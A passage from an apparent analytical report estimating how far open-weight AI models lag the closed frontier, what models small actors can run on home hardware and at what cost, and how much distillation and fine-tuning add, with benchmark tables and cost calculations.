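| Oct 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Dec 2026 | AISI | Hacking, new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |
| Dec 2026 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Dec 2026 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis index | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

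DeepSeek V4 Pro alone has lags ranging from two months to eight. DeepSeek's own results put it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. AISI got five months on short hacking tasks and more than seven on the simulated network, and CAISI got eight months overall. CAISI's scores on individual benchmarks show where the difference comes from:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
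|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |

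Public tests can overstate a trailing model's ability, because developers can train it on tasks that closely resemble the test questions, and the questions themselves can end up in the training text. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But CAISI found it much weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished test that CAISI wrote itself.

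Every company has some reason to train for benchmarks, but the incentive may be stronger for companies that are behind. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article on Z.ai's next model, argues that rankings directly affect Z.ai's share price and its ability to raise money. It also says that companies across much of the industry routinely buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. American companies have more paying customers, and so get more feedback from real work, which may make them less dependent on benchmark scores. If so, the lag on real work could be longer than even private benchmarks suggest, but nobody has measured that lag directly.

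The second reason is that the benchmarks vary in difficulty. Both models in the table get nearly full marks in competition mathematics, so including many such tests in an average shrinks the gap. Public access to the tests doesn't fully explain the differences either, since CTF-Archive is public and shows the widest gap in the table. DeepSeek had not reported results for CTF-Archive, PortBench or ARC-AGI-2. The size of the gap may depend as much on whether a developer chose the test for its own announcement as on whether the test is secret.

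Other errors make open-weight models look worse than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, and small faults in how those companies run a model can lower its score. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro on chips it rented itself, and checked the setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published result on one benchmark. Closed developers may also have seen some questions from supposedly private tests. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, which might have made the closed frontier seem to advance sooner than it did. But CAISI measured a long lag on its own unpublished test, so these errors probably don't explain the whole difference between public and private benchmarks.

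The gap also depends on which subjects are tested. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, reports results from four tests of agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the combined measure, although the government institutes found K3 far behind on hacking that same summer. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their daily work. Interconnects suggests that GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than the leading American models, since a company with fewer kinds of customer can concentrate on the most valuable uses, such as coding. Z.ai's flagship model also can't process images, unlike its main rivals.

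### Unreleased models

All these lags are measured from a closed model's release, but the leading companies finish their models earlier. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after finishing its training. They also estimate that if Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, it released the related model Fable 114 days later. Companies spend part of this time on safety testing. Interconnects estimates that Z.ai probably takes days to release a model after finishing it, so it can spend the extra months on improvements.

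If Fable 5.1 had the same 114-day wait, counting from the end of training would lengthen K3.1 Pro's lag from 93 days to almost seven months. Updates to an existing model may come out faster, so 114 days is probably too long for Fable 5.1, but the measured lag is still a lower limit on the distance to the overall frontier. Government institutes sometimes test models before the public can use them or with some safeguards switched off, as AISI and CAISI did with the closed models in their tests of Kimi K3, but they see only what a company gives them.

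### Has the gap narrowed?

The spring 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks suggests that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The public and private benchmarks show the same pattern, so it is less likely to be due to chance. However, AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026.

The two findings can both be right. R1 was strongest in mathematics and reasoning, which many benchmarks of that time tested. Its release would have shortened the lag on general tests more than on hacking, where AISI still measured a lag of six months or more in 2025. The 17-benchmark comparison also ended before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the model with the shortest lag on AISI's tasks.

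The evidence for either trend is thin. AISI's two ranges overlap, and the newer one is based on two models. The 17-benchmark comparison used about 110 data points, and developers reported many of the older ones themselves. Because few benchmarks test every important model, its researchers also had to judge whether the first model recorded crossing each threshold could fairly be counted as the first. The rise in Epoch AI's estimate from three months to four is too small to mean much, since the confidence interval for the earlier figure included four and Epoch AI changed its method in between.

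Cloutier and colleagues argue that open-weight models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into periods and time how long an open-weight model took to match the first leading closed model of each. This took 8.5 months for reasoning models, from o1-preview to an updated R1 in May 2025, and 4.8 months for agents, from Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each period. But GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. A regular halving is hard to establish from three periods with that much freedom in choosing the starting model. The measure also leaves out the better models that closed companies have released by the time an open-weight model matches the first one of a period.

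Their other idea, that the gap moves in cycles, fits the evidence better. A leading company finds a new method and pulls ahead, then the others work out how to copy it. Raschka's figures for release days rise and fall in this way, with 71 days in July 2024, 130 in January 2025, 95 in July 2026 and 64 that November. The lag is clearly shorter than the 14 months it took to match GPT-4. The most defensible conclusion is that it has stayed between about two and ten months since early 2025, depending on the test, with no reliable trend.

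When the leading models improve faster, downloadable models can fall further behind in ability even if their lag in months stays the same. This happened to Kimi K3 with the jump in hacking ability in April 2026.

### A best case for small actors

Funded companies built all the models used to measure these lags. Amazon made Ergo, and Z.ai was worth about $65 billion on the stock market in July 2026, according to CAISI. A small actor who downloads one of these models is at least as far behind the frontier as the model is.

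Small developers usually have to wait a little longer for a model's weights than for its first release. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on its own service on 24 October but didn't publish the weights until 4 November. Raschka measures the lag using the date the weights were published, which suits someone who wants to run or modify the model. Most of the other estimates use the date of first release, so they leave out this delay.

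The best open-weight models are also very large. Maier notes that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a small actor needs a lot of hardware to run it. The figures therefore understate the gap for anyone who has to use a smaller model.

None of these lags measures how long a small actor would need to build such a model. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an earlier model that Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At $3 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation, that compute would cost about $12 million, excluding experiments, which is twelve times the volunteer group's entire budget.

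## Which models can a small actor run?

Anyone can download Kimi K3 for free, but running it takes a machine with enough fast memory to hold the weights. Memory usually limits which models a small actor can run.

### The memory calculation

A GPU works at full speed only on numbers in its own memory, and the best gaming cards have 24 or 32 GB. Epoch AI divides the memory a language model takes up into three parts:

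memory = weights + cache + overhead

The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by the eight bits in a byte. At 16 bits, a model with 27 billion parameters takes 54 GB, more than any gaming card can hold. Quantisation rounds the weights so that each takes fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model takes 13.5 GB.

The cache stores intermediate results for every token so far, which saves recomputing them. Epoch AI allows about 7 GB of cache for 8,000 tokens, plus 2 GB of software overhead. It counts 0.54 bytes per parameter instead of 0.5 because real 4-bit files are slightly larger. The 27-billion-parameter model then needs 14.6 GB for its weights, 7.1 GB for the cache and 2.1 GB for overhead. The total is 23.8 GB, which just fits on Nvidia's 24 GB RTX 4090. The 32 GB RTX 5090 can hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters.

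Longer texts lower these limits. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would take the cache to about 16 GB and leave room for only about 25 billion parameters on an RTX 5090. At the same rate, an agent that builds up 100,000 tokens would need about 80 GB for the cache alone. Newer models are designed to reduce this memory use. Qwen4-35B-A3B, released by Alibaba on 4 December 2026, uses more efficient forms of attention to save memory on long texts, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

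Rounding lowers a model's quality somewhat. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, estimates that rounding to 4 bits loses one to three points on the Artificial Analysis index. Below 4 bits the loss grows, but people can limit it by rounding some parts of a model more than others. A programmer known as antirez fitted the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Flash into 81 GB by storing most of it at about 2 bits and the most sensitive parts at 8.

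Kimi K3's weights alone should take 2.8 trillion parameters × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 1.4 TB, which would fill 44 cards of 32 GB. Featherless, a company that hosts open-weight models, puts the actual files at 1.56 TB, or 49 cards. The RTX 5090 cost just under $2,500 in August 2025, so 49 would cost about $120,000, not including the computers to put them in, while a hobbyist could buy four. Further quantisation would help little, because Moonshot already publishes K3 at 4 bits.

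### Mixture-of-experts models

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 896 sub-networks, called experts, and uses 16 of them at a time, so each token involves 104 billion parameters, less than 4% of the total. This saves computation but not storage, because the next token may need different experts. It does make slower memory usable, since the machine has to read only the active weights for each token:

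tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ size of the active weights

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* shows how much a model's speed depends on the number of parameters it uses for each token. Apple's M4 Max laptop chip reads 546 GB from memory a second. A 70-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights for every token has to read about 40 GB each time, and produces 8 to 12 tokens a second. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B is larger but uses only 5 billion of its parameters for each token, and produces 40 to 60 tokens a second.

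Home users can therefore keep the experts in a computer's ordinary memory, which is slower than a GPU's but much cheaper. In December 2026, Axel Labs ran the 748-billion-parameter DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a single RTX 4090 and a large amount of system memory, as Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a Hugging Face post, proposes running K3 on an old two-processor server with a GPU. The memory in such a server can deliver at most about 400 GB a second, and K3's active weights take about 52 GB, so the server could generate at most roughly eight tokens a second. That would be fast enough for someone willing to wait for a single answer, but an agent that had to write 100,000 tokens would take at least three and a half hours.

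Computers with unusually large memories are another option. In November 2025, Willison (2025) relayed a demonstration of the one-trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking running at 15 tokens a second on two Apple Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each. K3's files would need four of these machines.

### How far behind are single-GPU models?

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models for a single gaming card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It calculated the largest model that would fit on the top card of the day, then fitted one trend line to the best scores among models of that size and another to the best scores overall. The average lag between the lines was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.3 and 7.4 months on two sets of difficult exam questions, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people choose between two anonymous models' answers.

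Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result also suggests this, because LM Arena has no fixed questions to train on, although developers can tune a model to please its voters. Most of the small models' scores also came from full-precision versions, which do slightly better than the 4-bit copies that fit on the card. But Epoch AI left out models that need system memory as well as the card's own, and including them would shorten the lag a little.

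Newer results suggest a similar or slightly shorter lag. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. GPT-5 was eight months old by then, and medium was not its best setting. The leading closed models scored 57.

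The successor, Qwen3.8 27B, came out in August. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called it "a truly astonishing model" because it scored within a point of GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind the closed frontier on this index when it came out in June, so a 27-billion-parameter model was a little over five months behind in August.

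That is hard to take at face value. In a conference talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that a single RTX 5090 would run a model of GLM-5.2's class in roughly 18 months. Judged by the index, it took about two months. Either small models improved much faster than a specialist expected, or the index leaves out much of what makes GLM-5.2 useful.

Small models have less factual knowledge than large ones. On Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, which subtracts points for wrong answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42, the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored −30, and GPT-5 at medium effort scored −10. A model stores facts in its parameters, so a small model can't recover a missing fact by reasoning for longer. It can look the fact up with a search tool, but search helps more with single facts than with broad expertise.

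Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt its index around nine tests, many of them long office, programming and science tasks. On the late-2026 version, Qwen3.8 27B scores 20, against a median of 11 for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*. Its score fell from 52 because the tests changed. It reaches 20 only at its highest reasoning effort and scores 10 with reasoning switched off, so a home user has to wait longer for the better answers.

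The newest model of this size is Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and activates 3 to 4 billion at a time. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide from a company that makes quantised models, reports that the model scores 21.2% on the difficult Terminal-Bench 4.1 test. At 4 bits the model takes 20.5 to 24.7 GB, so on a 24 GB card only the smallest 4-bit versions leave any room for the cache. It also has a large table of common text patterns that can stay on the computer's disk, which adds knowledge without using GPU memory.

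### The largest open models are outgrowing home hardware

Kimi K2 Thinking's files took up 658 GB in November 2025, and K3's were 2.4 times as large eight months later. DeepSeek's Flash models, the smaller ones in its range, grew from 284 billion parameters in April 2026 to 748 billion by December. Memory in home hardware has grown much more slowly. The top gaming card went from 24 GB to 32 GB between its last two generations, and Apple's most expensive laptop has stayed at 128 GB since 2023.

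In August 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.8, with 27 billion parameters, and Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion. That month, the best model small enough to run at home scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Z.ai's new large model, GLM-5.3, scored 60, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Home users were therefore eight points behind the best models that a well-equipped group could download.

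Small models have kept improving even as the largest moved out of reach. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a single gaming card were gaining 125 points a year on LM Arena, while the frontier gained 80. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* compares the best models that would fit on a 128 GB laptop in May 2026. On the index it uses, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 47 and took up 81 GB, while a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 46 and took up only 15 GB. The article's claim that laptop "intelligence" doubles every 10.7 months is less useful, because a score of 20 on the index doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 10.

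### Own hardware, rented servers and paid services

A small actor can run an open-weight model on hardware it buys or a server it rents, or pay a company that already runs the model. These companies charge per million tokens, with separate prices for the text a model reads (input) and the text it writes (output).

| Route | Model | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Own computer | Qwen3.8 27B | $5,000 once |
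| Own gaming cards, 49 | Kimi K3 | $120,000 once, cards only |
| Rented H100 | Qwen3.8 27B | $70 a day |
| Rented server, eight B300s | Kimi K3 | $1,050 a day |
| Paid service | Qwen3.8 27B | $3.00 per million output tokens |
| Paid service | GLM-5.2 | $4.40 per million output tokens |
| Paid service | Claude Fable 5 | $50 per million output tokens |

The prices for GLM-5.2 and Fable 5 come from AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, a news page that summarises a Hugging Face report. The rental figures use $3 an hour for an H100 and $5.45 an hour, the median advertised price, for recent chips. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the rental company Vast.ai, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips for K3, which have 2.3 TB of memory in total. Yotta Labs (2026), another rental company, sets the minimum at about 2 TB and warns that eight GPUs with 192 GB each would have room only for the weights. At $5.45 an hour per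 chip, a hobbyist's $10,000 would run K3 on eight B300s for nine or ten days.

For ordinary writing, a paid service is usually cheapest. The investor Tunguz measured Qwen3.8 27B at 52 tokens a second on a laptop. Running day and night, it would generate 4.5 million tokens a day, which a service sells for about $13. At that rate, a $5,000 computer takes about a year to pay for itself, before electricity. A rented H100 has to generate 24 million tokens a day, or about 280 a second, to be cheaper than the service, which requires handling many requests at once.

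Agents change the calculation because they reread their earlier work at every step. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Qwen3.8 27B read 77 tokens for every one it wrote, and a task cost $3.53 on average. A home computer running such tasks nonstop might recover its price in about five weeks, or longer if it reads slowly. The saving is larger compared with frontier prices, though a laptop that replaces frontier services runs a weaker model. On one day in February 2026, Tunguz used 84 million tokens, mostly on research and agents, which would have cost about $756 at the leading American companies' rates.

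How much cheaper open-weight models are depends on which models and prices are compared. GLM-5.2's output costs less than a tenth as much as Fable 5's. But in July 2026, Tunguz compared leading open models with the older GPT-5.2, assuming nine input tokens for every output token, and found that the median open model was only about 15% cheaper.

Old abilities get cheaper very quickly, whichever way a developer gets them. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected token prices from April 2024 onwards and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, so their figures include the extra text that reasoning models write. The price of a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The software engineering data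 were too sparse to establish that the price fell at all.

A job that costs a hobbyist $10,000 today might cost $1,000 to $2,000 in a year. Some of that fall comes from competition between services and from cheaper chips, neither of which helps someone running models on a gaming card they already own. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods alone cut the cost about threefold a year, and that saving does reach existing hardware. But the cost of running the benchmarks on current models has stayed flat or risen, because newer models are larger and reason for longer, so people who always want the best model have not seen their bills fall.

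### What running a model oneself adds and loses

Users who run a model on their own machine can give it confidential documents without sending them to anyone. Towards AI's newsletter *TAI #208* recommends Google's Gemma 4 12B for work such as sorting private files and extracting details from them. At 4-bit precision, the model takes 6.7 GB and fits on a 16 GB laptop. Users can also modify a model they run themselves if its licence allows. Alibaba's licence for Qwen4-35B-A3B lets anyone modify the model and use it commercially.

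Bans like the one on Claude Fable do not affect a downloaded model, and no company can retire it. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that some older models became more expensive because the cheapest services had stopped offering them. Because no company controls a downloaded model, none can notice or stop its misuse.

A small actor who runs models on its own hardware mainly loses access to the best models, and then speed. Tunguz gave 25 routine tasks, such as summarising articles, to DeepSeek V4 Flash through a hosted service and to two Qwen models on a laptop. Another model graded the answers blind, and all three scored about 8 out of 9. The service took 1.1 seconds on average, while the laptop models took 7.2 and 10 seconds, mostly because they wrote much more reasoning before answering. The nearly identical grades suggest that the tasks were too easy to show a difference in ability. For work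 at that level, a small actor using a local model waits a few seconds longer for each answer.

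## How much can distillation and fine-tuning add?

A small developer can also fine-tune a downloaded model, usually with a thousand to a million new examples. In distillation, a stronger "teacher" model writes the examples used to train a "student" model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, credits distillation with making some fine-tuning much more efficient since January 2025, when DeepSeek used R1's written reasoning to train a set of smaller models.

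### The steps

A basic distillation project goes like this:

1. The developer chooses prompts, such as maths problems or programming tasks, in the area where the student should improve.
2. The teacher answers them, ideally with its full reasoning. Where software can check the answers, the developer throws out the wrong ones.
3. The student learns to predict the remaining text, as in pretraining but with far less of it.

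Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the prompts are now often the hardest part to get. Current models learn to carry out long tasks on a computer, so a good prompt often has to come with a working software environment.

Fine-tuning all of a model's parameters takes several times as much memory as running it. Many small developers therefore use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, LoRA replaces it with W + AB, where A is a tall, thin table and B is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16.8 million entries. If A has 16 columns and B has 16 rows, they have about 131,000 entries in total, less than 1% as many. A variant called QLoRA also stores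 the frozen weights at 4 bits each, which makes it possible to fine-tune a 27-billion-parameter model on a single gaming card.

Distillation originally meant something narrower. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described how to train a small network to match all the probabilities that a larger one assigns to the possible outputs. For a language model, let q(k) be the teacher's probability that token k comes next, and p(k) the student's. Training minimises

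−Σₖ q(k) log p(k)

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. A developer who has only the teacher's text knows just the token y that the teacher chose, and so minimises

−log p(y)

If the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60%, "therefore" 30% and everything else 10%, Hinton's method passes on all of these probabilities at once. A written answer shows only that the teacher chose "so", and the student has to see many answers before it learns the rest. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that companies selling access to a model don't reveal the probabilities that Hinton's method needs. Training on a closed model's text is therefore better described as training on synthetic data, although most people now call it distillation. A developer with an open-weight teacher can still use Hinton's method.

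In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the student learns from its own attempts at problems. A developer can't buy these attempts from someone else's model, and generating them takes most of the compute.

The two methods can overlap. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes training a small model with reinforcement learning on physics problems that a frontier model wrote. The small model developed its own style of reasoning, but the frontier model's knowledge of physics still limited what the small model could learn. Copying a frontier model's reasoning has its own weakness, because that reasoning may rely on facts the small model never learned.

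### What a small project costs

Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, estimate the compute with two formulas. N is a model's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the examples:

teacher FLOP ≈ 2 × N(teacher) × D

student FLOP ≈ 6 × N(student) × D

Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. Training takes about four more, to work out how each parameter should change.

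Their example is an 8-billion-parameter student of R1. They assume 800,000 examples of 750 tokens each, or 600 million tokens, and count all 685 billion of the teacher's parameters. The teacher then needs 8.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the student 2.9 × 10¹⁹. Together they take 622 hours on one H100, or about $1,900 at $3 an hour.

That result is about right, but only because two errors partly cancel. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, so the teacher's share is about 18 times too high. The token count is too low, because Epoch AI puts R1's examples at around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion in total. With both corrections and 40% utilisation, the project takes about 340 GPU-hours and costs about $1,000. This probably understates the teacher's cost, because chip utilisation is much lower when generating text than when training.

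A small actor would normally pay a service for the teacher's answers, so market prices are a better guide. This table uses the prices from late 2026, 5,000 tokens per example and one training pass on rented H100s:

| | 1,000 examples | 800,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 5 million | 4 billion |
| Answers from GLM-5.2 | $22 | $17,600 |
| Answers from Claude Fable 5 | $250 | $200,000 |
| Training an 8-billion-parameter student | $0.50 | $400 |
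| Training a 32-billion-parameter student | $2 | $1,600 |

Buying text from the teacher model costs far more than training the student. A hobbyist with $10,000 could train a student at the scale DeepSeek used for R1's students, but couldn't buy the examples from GLM-5.2. Generating examples at home would be cheap but slow. A laptop that runs Qwen3.8 27B at 52 tokens a second would take just over a day to generate 5 million tokens and almost two and a half years to generate 4 billion. The cheapest option is to download examples that someone else has already published.

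### What R1's students kept

Epoch AI collected benchmark scores for four student models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on R1's output. AIME is a maths competition for high-school students, MATH is a set of easier maths problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
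| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

At 4 bits the 32-billion-parameter student fits on one 32 GB gaming card, and it scores within ten points of R1 on every test. The losses grow quickly below that size, and the GPQA scores understate them because each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. If a model guesses whenever it can't answer, a score of s means that it can answer (s − 25) ÷ 75 of the questions. That is 62% for R1, 49% for the largest student, 32% for the 7-billion-parameter one and 12% for the smallest.

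The measured gap also depends on the test. The 7-billion-parameter student reached 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 70% of its score on AIME, so MATH alone would make the student look nearly as capable as R1.

These scores don't show how much the students gained, because the base models could already do some of the work. Wani and colleagues tested three other models before and after distillation from R1 or its May 2025 update:

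| Base model | AIME before | AIME after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 50.4% | 30.4% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.5% | 70% | 46.7% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 76% | 86% | 62% | 61.1% |

The two Llama models, which had not learned to reason at length before answering, gained a great deal, more in maths than in science. Qwen3 8B, which had already learned to do so, gained ten points in maths and nothing in science. The 2024 AIME questions were public long before these models appeared, so some of the maths gain may come from familiarity with the questions.

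Alibaba has already done this sort of training on the models it publishes, so a hobbyist who downloads one today gets most of the benefit without any fine-tuning and has less to gain from distillation.

### From Alpaca to Olmo 3

Cheap copies of commercial models first drew wide attention in March 2023. Researchers at Stanford fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, and called the result Alpaca. The examples cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. In the team's own blind comparison, people preferred Alpaca's answers about as often as the OpenAI model's.

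Two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that such comparisons were misleading. They trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first rated the best of them as highly as ChatGPT. But on tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning, the models improved little or not at all, except on tasks that the training examples had covered. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but got the facts wrong. The researchers concluded that a better base model would help much more than further imitation.

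In January 2025 a team at Berkeley released Sky-T1, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on 17,000 examples from QwQ, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. The training took 19 hours on eight H100s and cost about $450. Sky-T1 matched o1-preview on some maths tests but scored well below it on GPQA.

Weeks later, *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) did something similar with only 1,000 examples, starting from the same Qwen model and using reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $21 at $3 per GPU-hour. The resulting model nearly matched the Gemini model on the 2024 AIME.

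The $21 doesn't include the work of choosing the examples. The team collected Gemini's answers to about 59,000 questions, then picked 1,000 that were difficult and varied. Generating all 59,000 answers with GLM-5.2, at 5,000 tokens each, would cost about $1,300, or sixty times the price of the training. A follow-up version, s1.1, replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

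Some of s1's performance also came from extra computation while it answered questions. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the software made it continue, which raised its AIME score. The gains flattened out after about six extensions, and forcing the model to continue too often sent it into repetitive loops. The user has to run this extra computation on every question.

More examples still helped. DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter student, trained on 800 times as many, scored 73% on the same competition, compared with 57% for s1. Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether 1,000 examples could be enough to match DeepSeek's model.

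*Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which discusses the s1 work, argues that so few examples can have an effect because the ability to reason is already latent in the pretrained weights. On this view, the examples teach the model to use that ability by working in steps, checking itself and trying again. This is compatible with the 2023 result. Imitation can't supply facts that the base model lacks, but it can change how the model works, and working through a problem raises maths scores far more than a confident tone does.

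OpenThoughts, a university-led project, ran more than a thousand experiments to find the best recipe, testing which questions to use, how to filter the answers and which teacher to choose. It published the recipe and, in June 2025, released 1.2 million examples. Its 7-billion-parameter student scored about 54% on GPQA, five points more than DeepSeek's student of the same size. Its best teacher was the 32-billion-parameter QwQ, even though R1 scored higher on the tests. Lambert reports that the OpenThoughts and Olmo 3 teams have both had great difficulty updating their recipes to use stronger teachers, and that the best teacher is often an unexpected, smaller model.

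Small developers don't need the most expensive model as a teacher, but distillation is hard to plan. Interconnects notes that researchers have seen many cases in which a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. Developers therefore have to find out by experiment which teachers work, and the cost of the final run doesn't include the failed experiments.

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI published the data and code for Olmo 3 as well as the weights, which makes it a useful example of a complete recipe. Its fine-tuning data totaled 20 billion tokens, five times as many as DeepSeek used for the models it distilled from R1, and Interconnects considers ten times more a reasonable next step. The team used millions of GPU-hours on a government supercomputer, along with donated cloud credits, to produce synthetic data. Much of that compute went into processing and refining existing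 text, which can take many tokens for each one that ends up in the training set. Even at the median advertised price for older chips, about $1.06 an hour, a million GPU-hours would use up the volunteer group's entire budget.

### Narrow tasks

The clearest garage-scale success is on a very specific task. *MetroLLM-Bench* (Hendriks, 2026) tests whether a language model can run a ticket machine in a metro station, which involves planning routes, calculating fares and dealing with closures in six real metro systems. Hendriks collected 600 good solutions from two open-weight Qwen models and used them to fine-tune four smaller or equal-sized students with QLoRA on one RTX 5090. The nine training runs took 9.4 hours in total.

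| Student's parameters | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 74.2 | 81.2 | +7.0 |
| 4 billion | 89.3 | 91.3 | +2.0 |
| 9 billion | 89.4 | 91.0 | +1.7 |
| 27 billion | 92.3 | 91.4 | −0.9 |

The 4-billion-parameter student takes up 2.6 GB and scored 91.4, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort. But a simple program that called the tools in a fixed order, with no language model, scored 84.6, so the task leaves little room for a better model to score higher. On a wider score that also covers the quality of messages to passengers, the student was about a point behind GPT-5.4. It was weaker on questions about opening hours and the timing of closures.

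On the 238 test cases held out of training, the 4-billion-parameter model's gain was within the margin of error. The gain was clearer across all 955 cases, but most of those had supplied the training examples. The finding that larger models gained less is more convincing, because it appeared in both sets. The 27-billion-parameter model got worse, possibly because the card's memory limited it to shorter examples. Hendriks had started with a model that was already good at the task, and a small set of examples could only make it worse.

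*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for an even smaller student, a 600-million-parameter model that summarises and labels articles. The student processed 500 articles in about 7 minutes, compared with 5.4 hours for its teacher. It closed 58% of the gap to the teacher on summaries but only about a third on labelling, where showing the untrained model a few examples in the prompt worked just as well. The student also tended to invent details when an article was short, which the study traces to the teacher. When the researchers replaced the reasoning teacher with a non-reasoning one of the same size, the student's summaries were no better than the untrained model's.

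Small models can also improve by training on the output of commercial models, even though the companies that make those models hide the raw reasoning. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the output that GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash show users. The Llama model's score on grade-school word problems rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%. On the harder MATH problems, its score rose from 1% to between 12% and 16%, and it reached 11% when trained only on plain answers without reasoning.

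Part of the large gain on word problems probably came from learning the answer format, since a starting score that close to zero suggests that the untrained model mostly failed to present its answers in the expected form. The same student did about as well, at 57% and 15%, with an open-weight teacher of 7 billion parameters that showed its full reasoning and had itself been distilled from R1. Either the summaries from the commercial models left out what made those models better, or a 3-billion-parameter student can't learn much more from a stronger teacher. In both cases, access to a frontier model added little for a student of this size.

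### How much compute does distillation save?

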